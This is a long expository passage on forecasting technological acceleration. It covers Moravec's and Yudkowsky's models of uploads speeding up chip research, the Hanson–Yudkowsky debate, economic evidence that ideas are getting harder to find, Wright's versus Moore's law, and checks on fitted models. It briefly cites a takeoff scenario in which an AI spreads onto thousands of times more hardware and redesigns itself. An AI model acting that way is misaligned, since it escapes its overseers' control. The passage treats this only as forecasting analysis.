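If this integral stays finite as $Y$ goes to infinity, the uploads reach infinite speed at a finite date. Moravec thought his exponential curve "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he also tried weaker ones. If computer speed grows with the square of knowledge, it still becomes infinite at a finite date. If it grows only in proportion to knowledge, progress is exponential. Ord shows that in a narrow zone between these cases, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. The acceleration therefore requires computer speed to improve faster than linearly under human researchers, but not exponentially as in Moore's law.

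A quantity can follow this pattern for a long time and then stop, as world population did. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same form, $1/(C-t)$, to two thousand years of population data, and the fitted curve became infinite on 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published a month before that date, notes that the population is still finite.

### Whether speed is the right measure of research

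The derivation treats the researchers' speed as the only input that changes. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and complained that it left out things that even the simplest growth models usually include. He preferred the single aggregate of research labour that economists use, which counts speed of thought as only one component.

Yudkowsky replied that a society with chips a hundred times as fast could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or do some mixture of the two. It would choose whichever produced the fastest progress, so it should progress at least as fast as it would by only speeding up its researchers. Hanson conceded that a model could reasonably include a separate effect of speed on research labour.

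This answers the objection for the future but not for the past, when the number of engineers kept growing. If progress depends on their combined effort, $R$ relates computing power to the wrong quantity.

In the invented chip-research example used earlier, the total effort ever spent doubled every year and computing power rose as its 2/3 power, so computing power doubled every 18 months. That record is compatible with several futures. If the number of researchers stays fixed but they run on their own chips, the next three doublings take about 22, 30 and 43 months, and later ones take longer still. This is faster than the same staff would manage at human speed, but slower than the old trend. In Ord's notation, the rate of improvement is proportional to $A^{1/2}$, where $A$ is the level of technology, and the exponent would have to exceed 1 for the speed to become infinite. If the number of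 researchers also keeps growing as before, computing power settles into doubling every six months, three times the historical pace, but the speed still never becomes infinite.

A similar argument had followed Moravec's equations in 1999. Hal Finney had presented similar mathematics, but in the email thread *Re: Hans Moravec* he doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another participant objected that people doing such exercises were in effect trying to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

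### Factories, experiments and customers

The calculation also requires everything around the researchers to accelerate with them, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. In his scenario, the customers and investors are uploads too, and robots supply hands and senses that improve as fast as the chips. One commenter doubted that Intel could accelerate this way, because chip factories are enormously expensive and faster design helps only up to a point.

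A fixed delay in each cycle limits how fast progress can become. Suppose half of the initial 18-month cycle is construction and experiments that nobody can speed up. The first doubling still takes 18 months, but the next takes 13.5, then 11.25, and later ones approach nine. Even infinitely fast thinking would then only double the pace of progress. If the fixed part is a tenth of the initial cycle, doublings approach 1.8 months and computers become about a hundred times faster every year, which would still transform the world.

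Ord generalizes this result using the generation time, which is the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. Speed can become infinite only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. If they can't fall below some minimum and each trip brings the same proportional gain, growth settles into a faster exponential. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around an AI model, may take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the whole. Designing a successor to today's most advanced lithography takes decades.

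For research limited by hands and sensors, Yudkowsky proposed replacing $R$ with a curve for their improvement and solving the equation again. In 2013 he added that these technologies had generally improved more slowly than computing, so fast thinkers could soon be waiting for clumsy robots to finish their experiments. He expected astronomers who thought twice as fast to be twice as frustrated about their share of telescope time. Mathematicians, at the other extreme, are limited almost entirely by thought.

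He also argued that most fields are closer to mathematics than to astronomy, because most laboratories shut down overnight. If instruments were the main limit, someone would keep them running while the researchers slept. This is clever evidence about something otherwise hard to observe, but it is mixed for chips, since designers go home at night while chip factories run around the clock. He expected more money to go to whatever was slowest, though he admitted that building better instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm.

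### Tools that were already improving

Tyler disputed the claim that the researchers behind the historical record stayed constant. He argued that their brains hardly changed but their computers, software and culture kept improving, and he credited culture and machines with the difference between mud huts and skyscrapers. In his view, the 18-month doubling time already includes the feedback from better tools, so there is no reason to expect uploads to exceed the old trend.

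The first half of this argument is sound. If better tools made each hour of engineering more productive, then successive doublings required more and more effective research, and the true research curve is less steep than $e^y$. Uploads would then accelerate less than Yudkowsky's equation implies, but it doesn't follow that they wouldn't accelerate at all. Tools improved during the period of the record while thinking speed stayed fixed, so the record shows the effect of better tools but not of faster thinking. Moravec's mixed equation includes computers that help human researchers, and it still departs from the old trend once the computers do most of the work. In a later discussion, someone asked Tyler for an altered equation in which improving culture prevents the acceleration, and he referred to his earlier writings instead of supplying one.

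### The argument in 2013

Yudkowsky returned to the argument with a story about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 2001, Yudkowsky had asked Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued at the same pace after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied, on the spot, that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because the trend depends on how hard chips are to improve and how fast engineers can work through the difficulties.

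He now described his disagreement with Hanson as a conflict between two principles of forecasting. The first, the outside view, is to predict a project's outcome from the results of similar projects. Psychologists have found that this often works better than reasoning from the project's details. The second principle comes from the economist Robert Lucas. When the US Federal Reserve stopped trying to restrain inflation in the 1970s, employers and workers changed their expectations, which shifted a familiar trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Lucas concluded that a regularity observed under one policy may not hold under another, and that forecasters should model its causes.

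Yudkowsky considered Moore's law a regularity of this kind. He agreed that the outside view works well when new cases resemble old ones, but complained that everyone who applied it to machine intelligence chose a different comparison. Kurzweil used Moore's law, Hanson used the arrival of farming and industry, and an online critic used predictions of a coming new world, none of which had come true. Lucas's argument shows that the calendar trend might break, but it also weakens confidence in $e^y$, which comes from the same period and might change too if researchers became a thousand times faster.

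In his conclusion, Yudkowsky repeated the series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months but wrote that one might reject both the number and the shape of the curve. He defended only the qualitative claim that researchers who could use their results to speed themselves up would progress substantially faster than the old trend. He also no longer expected faster chips to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms seemed more important to him, and an AI could spread onto existing computers much sooner than anyone could build a new generation of chips.

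To defend the qualitative claim, he challenged sceptics to produce a curve of increasing difficulty that would prevent an explosion. For uploads to keep doubling computing power every 18 calendar months, each doubling would have to take twice as much subjective time as the last. If difficulty had always risen this steeply, human engineers would have taken 18 months for one doubling, then 36, then 72, which contradicts the record. The sceptic would have to assume that chips suddenly became harder to improve just as uploads took over. The challenge works if the past doublings all took about the same amount of research. If each doubling needed many more engineers than the last, difficulty could have been rising steeply all along, and a curve without any sudden change could fit the human record and still prevent an explosion.

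## What the record of research effort rules out

Companies' research budgets provide partial evidence on whether each doubling of computing power took more research than the last. Economists had already used similar records to refute a popular family of growth models.

### Growth in proportion to research effort

In many growth models of the early 1990s, technology improves at a rate proportional to research effort:

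$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A$ is its yearly increase, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. A fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, and doubling that number doubles the growth rate for as long as the extra researchers stay. Yudkowsky's calculation about simulated engineers has the same form, with $S$ as the speed at which the engineers think. If that speed equals $A$, progress becomes infinite at a finite date, which is his result.

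*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) compared the prediction with the history of industrialised countries. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity was not growing any faster. Under the models, productivity growth that started at 2% a year should have risen to 10% by then. Changing $\alpha$ cannot fix this mismatch, because a constant raises or lowers the predictions for early and late years alike.

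Jones kept the assumption that research causes growth, but he let ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In its simplest form, his replacement is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S A^{-\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly research becomes harder. If $\beta$ is zero, this is the old model again. If $\beta$ is positive, growth can stay steady only if research effort keeps growing, and the steady rate is the growth rate of effort divided by $\beta$.

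The share of people who do research can't rise forever. Jones (2002) reports that in the United States it rose from about 0.25% of workers in 1950 to more than 0.75% in 1993. Once the share levels off, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, so in Jones's model population growth determines the long-run growth of technology. If a country doubles its researchers once and keeps them, the old model implies that its growth rate doubles permanently. In Jones's model, growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, leaving technology at a permanently higher level. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, describes the same division among idea-based models in general, with a larger population raising the long-run growth rate in some and the long-run level of income in others.

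Some economists, including Young (1998) in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, reconciled this evidence with constant research productivity by proposing models in which a larger economy also makes a larger variety of products. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, each product has the same number of researchers as before and improves at the same rate. National research effort would then rise greatly without growth accelerating, as Jones had found, even though research on each product was as productive as before. Testing this explanation required counting the researchers working on a single product.

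### Counting the researchers behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, 2017) covers computer chips, crops and medicines. It divides each technology's growth rate by the research effort that went into it, and calls the result research productivity. If the old model holds for individual products, this ratio should stay constant.

For chips, they measured progress by the number of transistors on a processor and assumed that it had grown by 35% a year since 1971. This rate is continuously compounded, so it corresponds to a doubling every two years, or 41% growth from one year to the next.

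Bloom and colleagues measured effort using the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment worldwide. They divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with a college degree, because part of a research budget pays for equipment and materials, and because wages rise over time. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. This method also gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less.

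By 2014 the effective number of researchers was 18 times what it had been in 1971, an increase of about 6.8% a year. The number of transistors on a chip was still doubling every two years, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been doubling about every 40 days by 2014. The variety of products can't explain the fall, because the measure of progress follows a single product. The published version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) keeps the 18-fold figure.

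The pattern extends beyond chips. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, and in most of the companies they examined; it stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5% of them. There were exceptions. Research productivity rose for cotton yields on one measure of effort, and it rose for cancer research until the mid-1980s before declining. Research therefore need not become harder at a fixed rate, and a constant $\beta$ is a convenient approximation.

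### What the count might get wrong

The most obvious difficulty is deciding which research to count. Chip companies also work on memory, graphics and power consumption, and conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung do a lot of research unrelated to chips. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the relevant share. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When they weighted each firm's budget by this share, effort rose only 8-fold, while a broader count gave a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gave a 347-fold rise, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. The main estimate could also overstate growth if it missed many small or forgotten early firms. Bloom and colleagues included companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor to reduce this risk.

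The wage series may also understate how fast the pay of an equally able researcher rose, because the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. If that pay rose one percentage point a year faster than the series shows, effort grew by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%, which is still roughly a 12-fold increase.

Another problem is that doubling the number of researchers may not double the useful work, because some duplicate one another's results. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation assuming that useful research rises as the 3/4 power of effort, and found that research productivity in chips fell by 5.1% a year.

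The estimated decline in research productivity is based on an assumed steady rate of progress rather than year-by-year measurements. If progress was slower, as Burg and Ausubel's figures for Intel's chips suggest, productivity fell even more than estimated, so correcting the assumption would change the size of the estimate but not its direction.

A deeper criticism concerns what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as a fixed percentage improvement, and they admit that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the conclusion reverses. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period, so by the end each effective researcher was adding more than a hundred thousand times as many transistors a year. The choice of unit matters a great deal for judging whether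 scientists have become less inventive. The old growth model is still wrong under either definition, because its prediction is about percentage growth and that prediction fails.

The count also doesn't reveal why research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies may have shifted towards research that protects their market position, or that governments may have spent too little on basic science. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, adds that physical limits and rising unit costs operate together in chip-making and are hard to disentangle. The cause matters for forecasts. If research became harder gradually, the old pattern may continue for a while, but a physical limit could stop progress however much effort companies add. The blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* criticises one part of the chip study but accepts its broad conclusion. It attributes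 much of the recent slowdown in computing to the fact that the industry can't increase its research effort at the old pace indefinitely. ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards.)

None of these criticisms makes it plausible that research productivity in chips stayed constant, because even the smallest published estimate is an 8-fold fall.

### Two unknowns and one equation

Bloom and colleagues point out that help from another field would appear in their data as higher research productivity, so it couldn't have caused the decline they found. The same is true of help from better computers. The measured decline is consistent with either a small rise in difficulty and little help from computers, or a large rise and a lot of help. Intel's growing use of computers is also consistent with both.

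To separate these effects, let the growth rate of chip performance be

$$g = S\,A^{-b}\,C^{\,e}$$

where $S$ is research effort, $A$ is chip performance and $C$ is the performance of the computers that the engineers use. The exponent $b$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and $e$ is the elasticity of progress with respect to the engineers' computing power. (The units make any constant in front equal to 1.) Engineers have always worked with roughly the best chips of their own time, so historically $C$ has moved with $A$, and the equation becomes

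$$g = S\,A^{\,e-b}.$$

If growth is steady, the rise in $S$ must exactly cancel the fall in $A^{e-b}$. In logarithms, $\ln S$ has to increase $b-e$ times as fast as $\ln A$. With the figures for chips,

$$b - e = \frac{0.068}{0.35} \approx 0.19.$$

Bloom and colleagues call this quantity $\beta$ and round it to 0.2. It is the smallest positive value among their cases, compared with 3.4 for the US economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast, not because chips were unusually hard to improve.

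The record determines the difference between $b$ and $e$, but not their individual values. Yudkowsky's guesses about Intel's engineers imply that $e$ is about 0.012, which would make $b$ about 0.21. If $e$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.69. Both pairs reproduce the past perfectly, but they give different predictions for what happens if the engineers' computers are replaced with older ones. The table shows the immediate effect of going back ten years, which means a factor of 102 with the 18-month doubling time in Yudkowsky's experiment and 32 with the two-year doubling time used by Bloom and colleagues.

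| Help from computers ($e$) | Rising difficulty ($b$) | Computers 102 times weaker | Computers 32 times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | no change | no change |
| 0.012 | 0.21 | 5% slower | 4% slower |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 37% slower | 29% slower |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 10 times slower | 6 times slower |

Estimating $b$ and $e$ separately requires a period in which the engineers' computers and the chips improved at different rates, and the record has no such period. A longer or more eventful history wouldn't help without one. Suppose the industry had doubled its research staff overnight in 1990 and halved it in 1995. Economists could have used the response to estimate $b-e$ more precisely, but they still couldn't have separated $b$ from $e$, because the engineers' computers would have kept pace with the chips.

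In practice, they didn't move together exactly, because Intel's computing capacity for chip design depends on how many machines it buys as well as how good each one is. That changes the arithmetic, but there is still only one equation for two unknowns unless capacity at some point grew unusually fast or slowly for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work. Intel presumably bought more machines when its designs needed more simulation, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

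### What this does to researchers on their own chips

Yudkowsky assumed, in his example of simulated engineers, that each doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research. With the figure of 0.19 from the count of researchers, each doubling takes about 14% more research than the last ($2^{0.19} \approx 1.14$). A fixed staff of human engineers would therefore have fallen behind Moore's law.

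If a fixed number of simulated engineers think at a speed equal to $A$, and the elasticity of progress with respect to thinking speed is $\eta$, the growth rate of their chips is

$$g = N A^{\,\eta - (b-e)}$$

where $N$ is constant. Their tools improve along with the chips, as tools did historically, so only the difference $b-e$ matters and the missing value of $e$ does no harm. Speed becomes infinite at a finite date if $\eta$ is greater than $b-e$. In Yudkowsky's version, where $b-e$ is zero, any positive $\eta$ was enough. With 0.19, the results depend much more on how useful fast thinking is:

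| Elasticity with respect to thinking speed ($\eta$) | If every doubling takes the same research | If each takes 14% more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite after 2.9 years | infinite after 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | infinite after 5.8 years | infinite after 9.4 years |
| 0.1 | infinite after 29 years | growth gradually slows |

These figures assume an initial doubling time of two years. The infinities are still unrealistic, but the figures show whether progress speeds up or slows down.

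The calculation also bears on Yudkowsky's challenge to sceptics. If $\eta$ is 1, rising difficulty prevents an explosion only if each doubling takes at least 100% more research than the last. The record suggests 14% more, and other ways of counting effort don't come close to 100% either. Weighting budgets by patents gives a difference of about 0.14, the broader count gives 0.22, and Intel alone gives 0.39. Allowing for duplicated work lowers the estimate to 0.15, which favours Yudkowsky. If ten thousand engineers accomplish less than their numbers suggest, the industry's expansion contributed less than it seems, so chips can't have been getting harder to improve so quickly.

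In the simplest version of Hanson's single total of research labour, a researcher who thinks twice as fast counts as two researchers, so $\eta$ equals 1. Combined with the chip data, this implies rapid acceleration, so a sceptic has to argue for a low $\eta$, fixed delays or a physical limit. The record of research effort can't exclude any of these. It covers only about 21 doublings, which the simulated engineers would soon exceed. It also covers only hardware, so research on AI software needs its own measurement.

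### Time or production

A similar ambiguity affects the most widely used rules for forecasting the cost of technology. In its general form, Moore's law means that cost falls exponentially with time. A rival rule, Wright's law, takes its name from Theodore Wright, who observed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane fell as a factory made more of them. According to Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

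$$\text{cost} \propto e^{-mt} \quad \text{(Moore)}, \qquad \text{cost} \propto x^{-w} \quad \text{(Wright)}$$

where $t$ is time, $x$ is cumulative production, and $m$ and $w$ are constants. If $w$ is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production lowers cost by 20%. People usually explain this as learning by doing, since workers and managers find better methods as they gain experience.

If Wright's law is right, a government can make solar panels cheaper by paying people to install more of them. If only time matters, the subsidy won't affect the price of later panels, and it would be better to wait.

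Unfortunately, cumulative production usually grows exponentially as well. If it grows at rate $h$, then $x \propto e^{ht}$, and putting this into Wright's law gives

$$\text{cost} \propto e^{-wht}$$

which is Moore's law with $m = wh$. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling lowers cost by 20%, cost falls by 20% every two years. A person with a calendar and a person with a production ledger would then make the same forecasts.

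Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every date in a series, they fitted each rule to the earlier years only and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law made the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind and was not quite rejected at the usual 5% significance level. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the rules. They also confirmed Sahal's explanation, finding that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case and that the estimated $w$ for each technology was close to $m/h$.

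One of the six rules, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, includes both time and cumulative production, so fitting it gives an estimate of how much each contributes. It closely matched the data it was fitted to, but its forecasts of later years were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. When two inputs rise together, a small fluctuation in the data can shift much of the estimated effect from one to the other without making the fit any worse.

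Fluctuations in yearly production help less than one might expect in distinguishing Wright's law from Moore's, because cumulative production smooths them out. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows mathematically that cumulative production can look almost like a smooth exponential even when yearly production varies erratically around an upward trend. Wright's law can clearly outperform Moore's only if the growth of cumulative production itself varies a great deal.

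There is also a problem of cause and effect. When a product becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of it, so falling costs can increase production as well as the reverse. Suppose cost falls by a fraction $m$ a year because of time and also falls with experience at Wright's exponent $w$. Demand grows at a rate $d$ for unrelated reasons, and a 1% fall in price raises sales by $\kappa$ percent. Nordhaus showed that someone who compares cost with cumulative production alone will then measure the exponent

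$$w_{\text{measured}} = \frac{m + wd}{d + m\kappa}.$$

Suppose cost falls by 5% a year entirely because of time, so that $w$ is zero. If $d$ is 10% and $\kappa$ is 1, sales grow by 15% a year, and the measured exponent is $0.05/0.15$, or about 0.33. Each doubling of experience would then appear to lower cost by about 20%, even though experience had no effect.

### Weapons as a natural experiment

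Separating the effects of time and experience requires products whose output rose and fell for reasons largely unrelated to their cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such products in the United States during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered weapons because they needed them in battle, and a board reviewing the War Department's purchases in 1943 wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also grew enormously and then levelled off or fell, rather than following the usual exponential path.

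Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month in September, and Ford had cut it sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car still fell almost without interruption. If savings had come only from making many cars at once, the labour per car should have risen when production dropped. The fall could have come from accumulated experience or from the passing of time, and one product isn't enough to tell which.

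Lafond and colleagues therefore combined three datasets covering many products. The first contains 152 monthly records of the labour needed to make aircraft, ships and vehicles, some from Ford's archives. The second, from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives, gives an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products. The third contains price indices for ten parts of the War Department. The correlation between time and experience ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 in these datasets, compared with above 0.9 in an earlier study of the chemical industry. Lafond and colleagues then estimated how much costs fell with each increase in experience and how much they fell each month regardless of experience.

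| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Effect of doubling experience, apart from time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% less labour | 33% |
| Costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 4% lower cost | 60% |
| War Department prices | 0.8% | 7% lower price | 54% |

Overall, experience and time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also describes their contributions as roughly similar. This is evidence against both laws in their pure forms, at least for wartime manufacturing. Wright's law alone would have overestimated how much extra production could lower costs, and Moore's law alone would have missed that effect.

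The exact shares are less certain. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war, and other plausible estimates raise the share due to time to as much as 70%. The War Department prices give the weakest evidence. The main analysis leaves out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices rose, and the estimated effect of experience is not statistically significant once the analysis includes time. When Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the uncertainty was too large to reject their original estimate.

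Calling the rest of the improvement "time" is also misleading. In the labour data, this time effect reduced the work per unit by 2.2% a month, or nearly a quarter in a year, which is too fast to be ordinary background progress. Factories were installing new machinery, and the government was spending heavily on research. The study had no monthly data on research for each product, and Lafond and colleagues think this may have inflated the estimated effects of both time and experience. They don't claim to know whether experience lowered costs because workers learned or because companies did more research as production grew.

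The war could separate the effects of time and experience because military orders changed production abruptly. A similar shock to the chip industry might do the same for the cost of chips, but it wouldn't separate $b$ from $e$, because engineers would still design each new chip on computers built from the chips available at the time.

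## When a model is only fitted and when data constrain it

Wartime orders let economists separate the effects of two inputs that normally grow together. Few progress models are tested this way, so people usually have to judge how strongly a good fit supports a model without such a test. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in December 2008, and a similar disagreement arose in 2025 over a widely read AI forecast.

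### Testing theories close to home

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, posted on 2 December 2008, listed several ways an AI's progress might suddenly jump. For example, the AI might spread onto thousands of times more hardware within minutes, or learn enough AI theory to redesign itself. Hanson replied the next day with *Test Near, Apply Far*, a short post on method.

Hanson argued that a neat explanation is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can invent an abstraction, a simplified way of dividing up the world, that makes sense of some distant or unusual event. He thought people should trust an abstraction only if it gives useful insight that they couldn't easily get from its rivals. To test that, they need many cases in which they can compare the rivals' forecasts and soon learn the answers. Familiar subjects supply such cases, unlike the distant future, which Hanson called "just the wrong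 place to try new things." He concluded that forecasts about the distant future should use abstractions that have already worked on familiar subjects.

He took an example from prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Companies often asked him whether these markets could forecast distant topics. He said yes, but told those with doubts to test the markets on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time, and to compare the results with those of other forecasting methods.

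Yudkowsky tested the rule on a past event by asking how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions that they could have tested before humans existed. Hanson answered that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". He thus conceded that even the most trustworthy tools available, which his rule identifies, may still be inadequate for something unprecedented.

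### Several theories for the same data

Yudkowsky's full answer, *Underconstrained Abstractions*, followed on 4 December. He agreed that people should check their ideas against history when they can, but objected that history often "verifies" several abstractions at once, more often for the combined result of many factors than for something as regular as atoms. His main example was Moore's law, because the same curve fits whether progress depends on calendar time, rising investment or researchers' thinking time. He compared a model of Moore's law that doesn't allow for faster researchers to a financial model that doesn't allow for falling house prices. Either may fit for years because the event it leaves out hasn't happened yet.

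He added that a correct abstraction still leaves open how to apply it. In 1988, Moravec estimated how much computing power a human brain uses and extended Moore's law to predict when a supercomputer would match it. By Yudkowsky's account, this implied human-level AI by about 2008. The supercomputers of 2008 were even larger than Moravec had expected, but human-level AI had not arrived. The hardware trend held, but Moravec had spent much less effort on the separate assumption that AI would arrive once the hardware was big enough.

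Yudkowsky also criticised a theory of economic growth in which people make new ideas by combining old ones. If there are $N$ ideas and people combine them three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

$$\frac{N!}{3!\,(N-3)!}.$$

A hundred ideas can be combined in threes in 161,700 ways, far more than anyone can explore, so the number of people available to explore them limits growth. Combining them in pairs would give only 4,950 combinations but lead to the same conclusion. The theory assumes only that there are more ideas than people to work on them, so a good fit supports at most that assumption, not the formula. Yudkowsky thought the formula was a poor description of how people come up with ideas. He allowed that the theory might be perfectly good economics, but he used it as an example of an abstraction that fits the data without being constrained by them.

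Hanson asked what followed from this. Growth theory has unrealistic parts, but hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing its abstractions with one another and with data, while Yudkowsky was offering new ones. Yudkowsky had claimed, for instance, that natural selection did not run into diminishing returns when it enlarged brains, noting that a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson thought this was far from enough to establish the claim. He also objected to the word "verify" because it sets a very high standard, and he was asking people only to "vet and validate".

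Yudkowsky then asked how many new assumptions Hanson would allow before a model stopped counting as vetted. He said his model of faster researchers needed fewer additions than Hanson's own 1998 paper, which had added machine workers to a standard growth model. Without a stated criterion, people could call any model "unvetted" if they disliked its conclusions. Hanson told another commenter that there was no clear line. Confidence should depend on how well people have vetted an abstraction and how far the new use is from the cases they vetted it on, both of which are matters of degree.

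Hanson's rule is sensible, but it doesn't explain how to measure the distance between a forecast and the conditions in which the model was tested. When economists use a growth model tested on many countries to forecast next year's output, they stay close to those conditions. The same tests don't help them predict what researchers who think a hundred times as fast would produce. The rule works best when the tests varied the input that will change in the future.

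Yudkowsky's objection has a limit too, because a flaw in a rival theory doesn't add support for one's own. Hanson made a related point later the same day in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. Yudkowsky had argued that most possible strengths of feedback lead either to stagnation or to an explosion, with little in between. Hanson imagined a company whose analysts try many models of demand for its product and find that sales grow either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. They conclude that a million-dollar investment is worthwhile even if the fast models have only a 0.1% chance of being right. Investors would be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so nothing rules out such growth in general. Hanson had not denied this, but was arguing that being able to write down explosive models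 is poor evidence that an explosion will happen, since whoever writes the models decides which ones to include.

### Checks on a fitted model

The simplest check is to compare the number of observations with the number of free parameters. A straight line can pass through any two points and a parabola through any three, so a perfect fit is not evidence for a model unless the observations outnumber its free parameters. The observations also have to be independent. Forty yearly values along a smooth exponential curve supply little more than two useful numbers, a starting level and a growth rate. A model with five free parameters could match all forty values and still leave three of them undetermined.

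Fitting a different type of curve to the same data also helps. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential one and then levels off at a ceiling. When the exponential curve has reached 1% of that ceiling, the logistic curve is only 1% below it, and at 10% of the ceiling the gap is only 9%. If the measurements are uncertain by 10%, nobody could tell from them at that stage whether growth is about to level off.

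In this example, the ceiling isn't identifiable from the early data. More data of the same kind sometimes solve the problem, because the curve eventually bends, but more data on human-designed chips wouldn't determine the effect of faster thinking. It therefore helps to ask what observation would determine each important parameter, and whether anyone has made it.

Successful predictions are stronger evidence than a good fit, because nobody can adjust a model to data that don't exist yet. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a written conversation from 2021, Ajeya Cotra pointed out that scaling laws had predicted the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 before it existed. These laws are formulas that relate a language model's errors to its size, training data and computing power. Yudkowsky accepted this as noticeable evidence for the people who had trusted the trend, since his own view had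 predicted the result less definitely. But he warned that someone who always bets on a trend continuing will win small amounts many times and then lose a large amount.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates his warning. Suppose one theory gives a 95% chance that a trend will continue for another year, and a rival gives 70%. Each year the trend continues multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. A year in which it breaks divides them by six. The first theory needs about six successes to make up for one failure, so a run of two or three correct predictions is only weak evidence for it.

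A trend may also depend on which quantity people plot. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2000 everyone was impressed that processor clock speeds rose every year and computers became noticeably faster. When that version of Moore's law ended, people plotted other quantities and the line looked steady again, although by his account home computers got a lot faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020. He worried that AI forecasters would do the same. If the number of parameters in a language model stopped tracking its abilities, they could switch to the number of training operations, then adjust that for numerical precision, and think afterwards that each change had been obvious. He thought in general that "the graphs are fragile and just break down one day", and that their meaning breaks down even earlier.

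Moore's law was about the number of transistors from the start, so a graph of transistor counts was not a defense invented later. But anyone who had used the law to forecast how fast a program would run on a single processor was wrong.

Shulman also expected trends to break, more often further into the future and when there were signs of an approaching barrier. Scaling laws had held while inputs grew by eight or nine factors of ten, so he was confident about the next two or so, but not about ten more. He noted that the forecast for GPT-3 had assumed a fixed design, which limited how much anyone could reinterpret it afterwards. Like Hanson's rule, his bases trust on the distance from tested cases, and it also quantifies that distance. It works only if forecasters say in advance which quantity they mean.

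Finally, a model should rule out some outcomes. Yudkowsky's early claim that progress should speed up "at some point" was compatible with any amount of slow progress. His *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (3 December 2008) did better by naming outcomes that should not happen if he was right. An AI that improves itself from a crude start should not climb to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Programmers should not be able to push an AI smoothly past human level without its ever understanding its own workings and taking off. He added that a smooth, programmer-driven rise to average human ability would count somewhat against him. Nobody could check these predictions in 2008 because they all concern AI near human level.

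Shulman later suggested a sign that could appear sooner. He would take Yudkowsky's view more seriously if a single discovery suddenly improved automated programming or competition mathematics by much more than the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had done. Yudkowsky agreed that such a jump was more likely on his view, but he did not predict that one would happen within the following three years. Its absence during those years would therefore have been only weak evidence against him.

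### One set of measurements, three starting dates

The choice of starting date can matter as much as the choice of curve. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a different doubling time for each of three periods and puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The last column illustrates the difference by extending each trend for a year from that value.

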